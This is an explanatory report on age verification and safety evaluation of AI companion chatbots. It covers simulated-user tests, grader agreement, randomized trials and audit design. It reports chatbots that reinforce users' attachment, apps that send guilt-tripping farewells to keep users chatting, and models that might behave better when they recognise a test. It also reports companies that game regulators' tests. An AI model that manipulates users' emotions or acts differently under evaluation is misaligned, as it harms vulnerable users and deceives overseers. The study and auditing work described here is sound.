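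The company can change the threshold at which the model treats someone as a minor. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle: catches 90%, flags 5% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
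| Strict: catches 97%, flags 15% | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

The middle threshold identifies 20,000 more minors than the lenient one and flags 36,000 more adults, fewer than two for each additional minor. The strict threshold identifies only 7,000 more minors than the middle one and flags 90,000 more adults, about 13 for each additional minor.

Mistaking thirteen adults for minors matters little if they only see an extra break reminder, but it matters more if they lose access to a companion chatbot until they send in a document.

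The same model would do worse on a service with a smaller share of children. If 2 percent of users were minors, the middle threshold would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged users would be adults. A company that tested its model on a group with equal numbers of children and adults could honestly report good results and still flag mostly adults once the model was in use.

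### Why removal figures do not give coverage

In the example, if every flagged minor stays flagged, the middle threshold gives 90 percent of minors the safeguards meant for them, which is a coverage of 90 percent. If a fifth of the flagged minors then pass a second check with an older relative's help, coverage falls to 72 percent.

The company could truthfully announce that it had placed 135,000 accounts under its protections for minors. That is more than the number of minors on the service, yet the model would have missed 10,000 minors. At the strict threshold, the company could announce an even more impressive 232,000 accounts, but the increase would come mainly from the model flagging more adults.

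Australia's removal figures have similar problems. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and had blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. Meta alone reported that the ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. But *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated that the removals would affect only about 1,194,000 young people. The 4.7 million accounts would be about four for each of them, and eSafety warns that this total includes unused accounts and several accounts held by the same person.

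A child who loses one account may have another or open a new one. In the children's survey, 35 percent of those who had accounts before the rule said a platform had shut one down, but only about a quarter of account holders had none left three months later. Some of that quarter may have closed their accounts themselves.

Like Tencent's count of its checks, the removal figures leave out the children the companies missed. Surveys can help find them, but here too parents and children gave different answers. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share of children with accounts fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, a much larger drop than children reported later. The surveys covered different ages and dates, so the gap doesn't directly measure what parents miss. But a growing number of parents don't know that their child uses social media, which is a reason to trust the children's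 answers more.

Coverage also changes over time, which matters for duties that last months. eSafety found that some platforms' models took months to flag a likely child with high confidence. If a chatbot flags a 15-year-old as a likely child at the end of her ninth week, an inspector who checks at the end of the twelfth will find her account properly protected, even though she has had the safeguards for only three of the 12 weeks. To assess the whole relationship, an inspector would also have to count the weeks each account was protected.

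Australian law doesn't set a minimum coverage for age checks. To prove a breach, eSafety, the online safety regulator, must show that a platform lacked reasonable systems for keeping out under-16s. Finding some children with accounts isn't enough. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The government has since proposed doubling the maximum penalties and letting eSafety compel companies to provide evidence of the steps they have taken, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*.

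### The case for age checks and the privacy case against them

The main argument for checking age is that some safeguards suit children but would be unreasonable for adults. A company that knows a user is 14 can block sexual roleplay, alert a parent or stop the chat at night without restricting anyone else. If the company relies on declared ages, children who lie about their age don't get these protections.

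Supporters can also argue that an imperfect check may still change what families consider normal. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Some children in the focus groups expected the rule to work better for younger children who had never had an account, because none of them would feel left out. None of this is evidence of better health, and most children reported little or no change in their well-being. But eSafety did not expect large effects after three months, particularly with so many accounts still open.

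The privacy objection is that a company has to examine everyone to find the minority who are children. eSafety suggests that platforms use signals such as a user's language, photos, voice, contacts and groups, and whether their activity follows school hours. A chatbot company can examine more, because people tell chatbots things they don't post in public. An adult who confides in a companion chatbot about loneliness may not want the company to analyze those conversations for signs of age, even if it never shares the result.

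Verification avoids some of that monitoring but requires a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says that Persona deletes both within seven days and doesn't pass them on, although OpenAI receives the user's date of birth or estimated age. Australian law bars platforms from making a government document the only way to prove age, and from using information collected for age checks for other purposes without consent. These protections reduce the risk of misuse, but users can't easily confirm that a company has deleted their photo.

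The objection is strongest when the check is both intrusive and easy to evade, because adults then give up privacy without much benefit to children. In the first months, Australia's platforms generally asked few people for proof, which protected adults' privacy but left many children's accounts in place. Stricter checks would probably find more of these accounts, but some children in the focus groups recognized that using identity documents or government databases would create privacy problems.

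### Safeguards for every user

A company doesn't need to know a user's age if it applies a safeguard to everyone. China's rules for AI companions require the two-hour reminder for all users, and New York's 2025 law does the same with notices that the user is not talking to a human. A child can't avoid such a safeguard by borrowing an adult's account, and an inspector can test it with any account, without posing as a minor.

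On the invented chatbot, a universal break reminder would reach all 100,000 minors instead of 90,000, and all 900,000 adults instead of 45,000. Showing it to the additional adults seems reasonable, since it takes only a few seconds to read and adults can become dependent on a companion too. Imposing a nightly shutdown or a ban on romantic roleplay on all adults would be much harder to justify, because many would see it as an intrusion into their private lives.

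A safeguard mild enough for every adult may be too weak for a vulnerable child. Some protections also can't be given to everyone, since a company can't alert a parent without knowing which users are children. Companies could therefore give everyone the mild safeguards and use age checks only for the stricter ones. The 10,000 minors whom the model missed would still see break reminders and be able to leave a conversation easily, but they would not get the protections reserved for children.

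## Tests and usage studies of chatbots over long periods

An age check can bring a 15-year-old under a chatbot's protections for minors, but it doesn't show how the chatbot treats her afterwards. Researchers study that by having software play the user and grading the chatbot's replies, or by following real people for weeks or months. They can read every reply to a simulated user, but that user can't become dependent on the chatbot. Following real people lets researchers measure loneliness and attachment, though they often can't tell which replies, if any, caused them.

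### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is usually another language model instructed to play a person. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four adults, including a 22-year-old computer science student and a recently widowed man of 58. Each conversation began with something ordinary, such as a homework question. In one version, the simulated user then expressed steadily more attachment. It first thanked the chatbot more warmly than the help warranted, then claimed a genuine connection, and finally treated the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in its life. It kept escalating even when the chatbot pushed back.

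In other versions, the simulated user came to treat the chatbot as human, came to depend on it, or did all three at once. The researchers also ran a control version in which the same characters chatted without doing any of these things. They needed this comparison to tell whether a chatbot was encouraging attachment or was just as effusive with everyone.

Conversations could last up to 12 turns of one message and one reply each. The simulated user could stop earlier if the chatbot resisted so firmly, or gave in so completely, that escalating further made no sense. Claude Sonnet 4 (again) and GPT-5.2 then graded each reply on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot welcomed being a substitute for human company. Grades ranged from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the user's attachment.

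Some researchers instead write the user's messages in advance. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* so that every model received the same words and any difference in the replies had to come from the model. But a scripted user can't react to the replies. If the chatbot asks how she is sleeping, her next message may still be about what to cook with pasta and an egg.

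### Companionship under pressure

Singh and colleagues used 800 conversations to test eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways at once, every model except the two Claude models scored significantly higher than in the control version. Average scores across all versions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. In one conversation about dependence, Grok 4.1 Fast replied, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

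The models' attachment scores also diverged as the conversations went on. Under combined pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by about 0.3 points a turn, fast enough to cover the whole scale in ten turns. GPT-5's stayed flat, and the Claude models' fell slightly.

Claude Sonnet 4 played the simulated user and was also the main grader, which could have favored the Claude models. GPT-5.2's grades put the eight models in almost the same order, so a biased grader probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the researchers did not vary the model that played the user, and Claude models may respond unusually well to a user played by Claude.

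*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots playing companions such as friends or partners. The researchers told the simulated user which harmful behavior to provoke, such as manipulation or control, but told the companion nothing about the test. They ran 1,300 settings on ten models at four conversation lengths. On average, 9.8 percent of conversations were unsafe at one turn, 19.7 at three, 25.1 at five and 28.1 at seven.

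The rise does not prove that companions behave worse as a conversation continues, because longer conversations contain more replies and a single unsafe reply meant the whole conversation counted as unsafe. If each reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of being unsafe, 51 percent of the seven-turn conversations would have failed (1 − 0.902⁷), far more than did. Among the seven-turn conversations that failed, 40 percent first did so in the second or third turn and only 16 percent in the sixth or seventh. But a one-turn test would have missed the 84 percent of failures that came after the first reply.

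At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.4 percent of conversations, while GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed in 49.8 percent. Newer models were not always safer. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, from 2026, failed in 51.1 percent.

### Obstructed exits and teenage users

Researchers can test in a few minutes how a chatbot responds to a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o exchange four messages with a companion app and then say goodbye, repeating this 1,200 times across six popular apps. In 37 percent of cases, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

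Unlike most of these tests, this one covered the finished apps people use, and the researchers also measured how such replies affect people. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a usage log, those extra minutes would look the same as minutes people had enjoyed.

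The test doesn't show how an app responds to a goodbye in the tenth week, because each simulated relationship had lasted only four exchanges. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, though the share was more than half among the longest ones.

Tests of how chatbots treat teenagers are harder to find, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left minors out. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 100 scripted four-turn conversations about invented Chinese adolescents. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each conversation from −2, for clearly helping with a risky plan, to +2.

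In ten of the scripts, the teenager first built a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. GLM-4-32B, which had the best overall score in the four-turn test, received a negative grade in six of those ten. Ten conversations are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and six failures are compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 83 percent. But the result shows that a model with a good overall score can still have a weakness that matters particularly for companion chatbots.

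### Distress spread over a conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Peart and colleagues tested whether a chatbot recognizes distress that a user reveals gradually. With three mental health support workers, they wrote five remarks for each of nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. A user with depression might mention sleeping badly, losing their appetite and avoiding friends while asking for help with everyday tasks.

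The researchers either put all five remarks in the 21st message or included one every five messages. Two of the support workers had already decided how strongly a good reply should direct the user toward help. The table gives the share of replies to the 21st message that met their standard, across more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | All five remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
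| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions were the same length, so the drop comes from spreading out the remarks, not from length. The support workers' own expectations hardly changed when the remarks were spread out.

The 3 percent figure overstates how poorly GPT-5.5 did, because the standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested getting support in 71 percent of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. The researchers also graded only the last reply, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor five messages earlier got no credit. They tested the models through an API, with reasoning switched off and without the extra safeguards a company may build into its app.

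OpenAI has added such a safeguard to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, they improved by 50 percent.

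OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. An improvement of 50 percent could mean that safe replies rose from 40 to 60 percent, leaving 40 percent unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, leaving 10 percent unsafe. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a user slowly giving up her friends for the chatbot would not trigger one.

### Few tests cross from one session to the next

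OpenAI's tests are unusual in covering more than one conversation. Singh and colleagues let their simulated user write as if time had passed, but they simulated each relationship in a single chat of at most 12 turns. They expect this to understate the problem, because documented cases of harm often involved months of daily use.

Researchers have built simulated users who return for many sessions, but most of these tests don't measure whether a chatbot encourages dependence. *ES-MemEval* (2026) follows 18 invented people through repeated sessions of emotional support and checks whether the chatbot remembers them correctly. *Momento* (2026) simulates a user whose preferences and goals change between sessions and measures whether the assistant completes its tasks. A chatbot could do well on both tests and still encourage dependence, and a better memory might even help it do so.

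*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated ten classrooms of students who repeatedly consulted a chatbot. Students with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than those in the control version. But the students were software, and the researchers used a language model to set how much each exchange changed their dependence. The researchers state that the numbers don't measure effects on people.

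None of these tests assesses whether a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations fosters dependence over weeks, which is the period that a law against fostering dependence covers.

### How far graders agree

Graders agree well when the question is concrete. Peart and colleagues asked an AI grader whether a reply suggested support, firmly told the user to seek it, or put the user's safety before the task. One of the researchers independently graded 80 replies, and the two sets of grades had a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

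Clinicians agree less often on whether a reply is good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that experts who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so those figures would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54.

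It is also hard to tell when a risk begins. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated safety system and clinical annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained a risk. But the annotators agreed on the turn where the risk began in only 61.3 percent of the conversations in which at least two of them had found one. A company that must act once a user shows signs of dependence could reasonably dispute when that duty began.

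| Graders | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI and people, Liao and colleagues | Whether the companion showed a particular harmful behavior | Kappa 0.95 |
| AI and one researcher, Peart and colleagues | How firmly a reply directed the user to help | Kappa 0.93 |
| Two support workers, Peart and colleagues | What kind of reply a scenario called for | 15 of 18 cases |
| Clinicians, OpenAI | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% |
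| Clinical annotators, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* | The turn at which risk began | 61.3% |
| Two AI models, Singh and colleagues | How far replies reinforced attachment | Rank correlation 0.80 overall, 0.47 within one model's conversations |

The rank correlation in the last row, which measures whether two graders put conversations in the same order, can mislead. The graders, Claude and GPT-5.2, easily agreed that Grok's replies were worse than Claude's, which raised the overall figure. They agreed much less about which of a single model's conversations were worse, and an inspector checking one company would have only that model's conversations to compare.

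The two graders also used the scale differently. Claude gave the lowest grade, 0, to 52.4 percent of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave it to 8.9 percent and mostly chose 1. The researchers made 24 comparisons to see whether each kind of pressure raised the matching score for each model. Claude's grades rose significantly in 22 of them, but GPT-5.2's did so in only 12. In seven comparisons, the graders disagreed about whether the score had gone up or down.

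The researchers traced this to one sentence in the grading instructions, which said that ordinary sympathy toward a distressed user could count as neutral. They meant that sentence to apply only to the dependence signals, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to everything. Whether a company passes such a test could therefore depend on how the grader interprets one sentence.

*CompanionBench* (2026) argues that grading chatbots with a single score for warmth rewards flattery, because a good companion sometimes has to challenge the user.

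### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users can't lose sleep or neglect friends, so tests that rely on them can't observe these harms directly. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Another wanted a character restored to how it was before an update, including its emojis and excited punctuation. A 12-turn conversation can't reproduce either experience because it includes no outages, updates or overnight breaks.

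Simulated users may also be too persistent or too blunt. Liao and colleagues compared several models and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user, and it provoked the most failures. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them. *CompanionSim* (2026) tries to make simulated conversations more realistic by giving the model example messages from real users, including people who posted their Replika chats online. The examples make the wording more natural, but they don't give the simulated user a real person's reasons for returning to the chatbot.

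A model that recognizes a test could also behave better than it would with a customer. Singh and colleagues write that, judging from the replies, no model suspected it was talking to software. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. A user who goes from asking about homework to expressing devotion within 12 messages, or who ignores every question about her health, gives a model some reason to suspect a test.

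### Trials with real people

Researchers can test a chatbot's effects on people by choosing at random who gets which version. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

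Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This finding made headlines, and Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. Because participants were not assigned to heavy use, the cause may run the other way, with lonely people talking to the chatbot more. The trial also could not test the effect of having no chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

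Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behavior more directly by adjusting the internal workings of an open model to make it friendlier or more distant. They gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendliest version joked, simulated emotions and claimed experiences of its own.

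People became more attached to the friendlier versions than to the distant ones, and their sadness at the end of conversations was about six points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly chatbot and lower with the friendliest one. The researchers found no effect on emotional or social health.

The month-long study showed changes that a single session would have missed. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same period, sadness at parting grew. In all, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more person developed this pattern.

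Kirk and colleagues also turned on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for only some participants. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who test without memory, although four weeks of short, scheduled chats may be too little for a shared history to matter.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 participants discuss personal problems for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who used the neutral one, rating it 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. They spent just as much time with other people, so a log of their activities would not have revealed the difference.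 In a separate experiment, 54.6 percent of people who tried all three chatbots preferred the flattering one.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 services. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and people in the two-week group saw others in person more often. Some had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

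Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the result doesn't directly concern companions. They also knew they had given something up, and may have expected to feel better for it. But people who had held an account for longer benefited more, while those who had used AI for the most minutes a day did not, so daily minutes would have been a poor guide to who was affected.

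Other trials give less cause for concern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with the companion app Replika to three weeks of word games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students who used a wellness chatbot than among those who did not. A chatbot may still be worse than a person. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness and chatting with a supportive chatbot did not.

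| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI, 981 people | 4 weeks | Text or voice; type of conversation | No significant effect of assignment |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people | 4 weeks | Friendly or distant chatbot | More attachment; no effect on well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people | 3 weeks | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Slightly less satisfaction with social contact |
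| Zhao and colleagues, 625 people | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| Replika trial, 183 people | 3 weeks | Companion or word games | Word games more habit-forming |

None of these trials lasted the three months the regulator asked about, and the largest ones recruited adults. Researchers could hardly justify assigning 15-year-olds to a chatbot they expected to make them dependent. The average effects are also small, but as with the South Korean curfew, a small average can include a large effect on a few people.

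### Longer studies and providers' own figures

Studies that follow people's own use last longer but separate cause from effect less clearly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 percent who dropped out, but the correction depends on assumptions about them. People who had become severely dependent or had happily lost interest might be especially unlikely to answer.

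Another study surveyed people every four months. PsyPost reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who used them more for social purposes felt more isolated at the next survey. Loneliness and heavy use may therefore each contribute to the other, though a third factor, such as worsening depression, could have driven both.

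Companies can observe far more people than any trial. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of users in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people.

Such a rare condition is hard to count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 unattached users, two-thirds of the 0.15 percent would be false alarms. The method would also miss attached users whose messages never revealed their attachment. OpenAI acknowledges that these conversations are difficult to detect and that its estimates may change.

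The figure is also weekly, so it doesn't show whether the same 1.2 million people are included all year or a different 1.2 million each week who soon lose interest. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time.

OpenAI also reports large improvements in how ChatGPT responds to attached users. According to an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation, its score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in the version of 15 August 2025 to 0.976 in the version of 3 October. The test used difficult conversations chosen by OpenAI, and the score measures compliance with OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. Clinicians saw a smaller change when they compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model, and counted 42 percent fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance. The two comparisons used different starting points, so they don't contradict each other.

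The two versions of GPT-5 are seven weeks apart. An inspector who began a three-month test of ChatGPT in mid-August would have been testing a substantially different model less than two months in.

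## How duties on AI relationships could be audited

China's gaming limits and the new AI companion laws both place duties on companies, but different parties have a reason to evade them. Gaming limits restrict how long children can play, so mainly the children want to get around them. A duty not to foster dependence restricts how the chatbot behaves, and the company may lose money by obeying it. A 15-year-old could use a chatbot under her own name and at permitted hours, and the company could still breach this duty through how the chatbot treats her.

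She might not complain about it either. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of the people who tried all three chatbots preferred the flattering one. When users enjoy a breach and the company profits from it, a regulator who waits for complaints will hear about very few cases.

Companies have cheated on official tests before. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software on certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Regulators' routine tests missed this. Researchers at West Virginia University raised the alarm after measuring emissions on the road.

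Meta's conduct in Japan, described in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, is more ambiguous. Internal documents show that Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scam ads. Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week. Meta replied that the deleted ads also disappeared from its platforms, so users benefited. That is a fair point about those ads, but regulators could no longer learn much from the searches about other ads on the platforms. A chatbot company could do something similar by training its model on the test conversations that researchers publish.

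Users can still get around a duty that depends on age. A girl using her mother's account loses any safeguard reserved for minors but keeps those the company owes to everyone. California's second companion law, Adam's Law, requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). For apps, in most cases, the phone or tablet's operating system will supply an age bracket based on the age entered at setup. A child who borrows a parent's tablet would presumably count as an adult, much as she would in a Chinese game.

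### Six layers of evidence

An audit that relied on a single method would repeat a mistake made with youth gaming limits. The table lists six methods that could compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | Who could run it | What it can establish | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-minor and evasion tests | Regulators, consumer groups, journalists | Whether a known minor gets the safeguards, and whether an easy way around them exists | The company recognizes testers or bars minors |
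| Test accounts kept for weeks | Independent laboratories | How the chatbot's conduct changes over a long exchange | The company spots the scripted accounts |
| Event records that resist tampering | The company, with an outside body as witness | Whether anyone altered the records later | The company never records some events |
| Access to records by age group | Regulators and approved researchers | How many users in each group got each safeguard | The company picks convenient definitions |
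| A panel of consenting users | Universities or health agencies | Whether users' sleep, friendships or dependence change | Participants hide their use, or the worst affected drop out |
| Random checks on small providers | Regulators, with help from app stores | How common breaches are outside the big services | A provider relaunches under another name |

Short, cheap tests suit some of California's new duties well. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that admits children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. A tester could check both limits in a day on a phone set up for a 14-year-old, then repeat the test on an adult's phone. The tester should also log in to a verified adult's account on a new device, because the Southern Finance institute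 recommended that games require a second identity check for such logins.

These limits start on 1 July 2027. The same law repeals California's three-hour break reminder on 1 January 2027, so the state appears to have no statutory break reminder for minors for the six months in between.

Running test accounts for weeks can reveal behavior that an afternoon's test would miss, but only if the laboratory can tell the effect of time from the effect of an update. Suppose it opens all its accounts on 1 March, and in early May the chatbot starts begging users to stay. The cause might be the length of the relationship or a new version of the model. If the laboratory instead opens a new batch of accounts every week, a change caused by an update will appear in every batch on the same date, while a change caused by time will appear in each batch's tenth week. The laboratory also needs to pair each account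 with one that chats just as often without expressing attachment, to see how the chatbot treats users in general.

The laboratory would have to test with the chatbot's memory both on and off. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off memory of past conversations by default for children, although a company may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it adds certain safeguards. A company could save time by offering a test copy of the chatbot with a clock that runs fast, but an auditor would have to trust that the copy behaved like the real product.

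### Records the company can't quietly change

China's national gaming log records when a player comes online and goes offline, but not the on-screen warnings. A useful record for chatbots would add the reminders shown, the model version, the age group the company assigned to the user, and how quickly the service stopped after the user asked to leave. It would not need to include the conversation.

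A company that keeps its own records could edit them before an audit. One established way to expose such edits is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and changing a single character in the record changes the code. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one, and the company sends the latest hash to an outside body every day. If an employee later deleted evidence of a missed reminder in March, the hashes from that record onward would no longer match the outside body's copies.

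The chain can't prove that a record was true when it was made. A company could log a reminder that never appeared on the screen. The test accounts help because the laboratory knows exactly when they chatted and what they were shown. It can request the records of several thousand accounts, with the test accounts hidden among them, and compare the test accounts' records with its own recordings.

Researchers also need to know users' ages. Zendle and colleagues had data on seven billion hours of playtime but could not separate children from adults. For chatbots, the record should therefore include the date of any change in the age group the company assigned to a user.

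Researchers can use such records without taking copies of anyone's data. They can send their analysis code to a secure computer run by the company or a regulator and receive only tables. The host can withhold any figure based on very few people. It can also apply differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the remaining figures so that any one person's presence hardly changes the result. An error of ten makes no practical difference to a count of 12,000 missed reminders, but it makes a count of 15 useless. The method therefore protects individuals but hides harm to very small groups.

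Some duties concern what a chatbot says. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special relationship with the child, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. An auditor could run a grading model on real conversations inside the company's systems and remove only the grades. Graders often disagree about such judgments, so people would still have to check a sample of the conversations, preferably from users who had agreed to the review.

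### Real users and small companies

A company's records don't show how many children it failed to recognize. A panel of young people who agree, with their parents, to share data on their app use could fill that gap, especially if it covered every device in the home. If a panel included 500 minors who used a chatbot, and the company had classified 350 of them as minors, its age checks would have identified about 70 percent of the chatbot's minor users, give or take four points.

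Researchers could also use the panel to measure sleep, loneliness and time with friends, which they cannot measure with test accounts. The panel would have to be large because some effects in recent chatbot trials were around a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. They would also need a fair comparison, since lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots. A company could provide one by randomly assigning some users to get a reminder every hour and others every two hours, where the law permits both.

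Small providers need separate checks because users can move to them. The California Legislature's undated analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. Strict rules in one place can also shift harm to other places. When Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, the company's own analysis found that its systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries.

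Suppose five out of 100 apps ignore the rules and all five are obscure. An audit of the 20 most popular apps will find none. A random sample of 20 has a 68 percent chance of including at least one. The regulator could do both, since a breach by a popular app affects more people.

### How many tests are enough

A regulator who wants to be 95 percent confident that a safeguard fails less than 1 percent of the time needs 299 independent tests with no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 tests (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

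| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one test fails, the regulator needs 473 tests in all to reach the same conclusion. A safeguard that fails only 0.2 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests, so a rule that punished any failure would often punish a company that had met the target.

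Even rare failures add up over a long relationship. If a reminder works 99 percent of the time and a user has one session a week for 12 weeks, the chance that it works every time is 0.99¹², or about 89 percent, so about 11 percent of users would miss at least one reminder.

This assumes that failures are independent. Among 100,000 users, a 1 percent failure rate produces about 12,000 missed reminders in 12 weeks. These could be spread over about 11,400 people, most of whom missed one. Or the reminder could fail every week for the same 1,000 people, perhaps because of a fault on one type of phone. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs records that follow individual accounts to distinguish them.

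Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. If a court treated one missed reminder as negligent for each of 11,400 children, the maximum would be $57 million. A court might well decide that 99 percent reliability was not negligent, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate.

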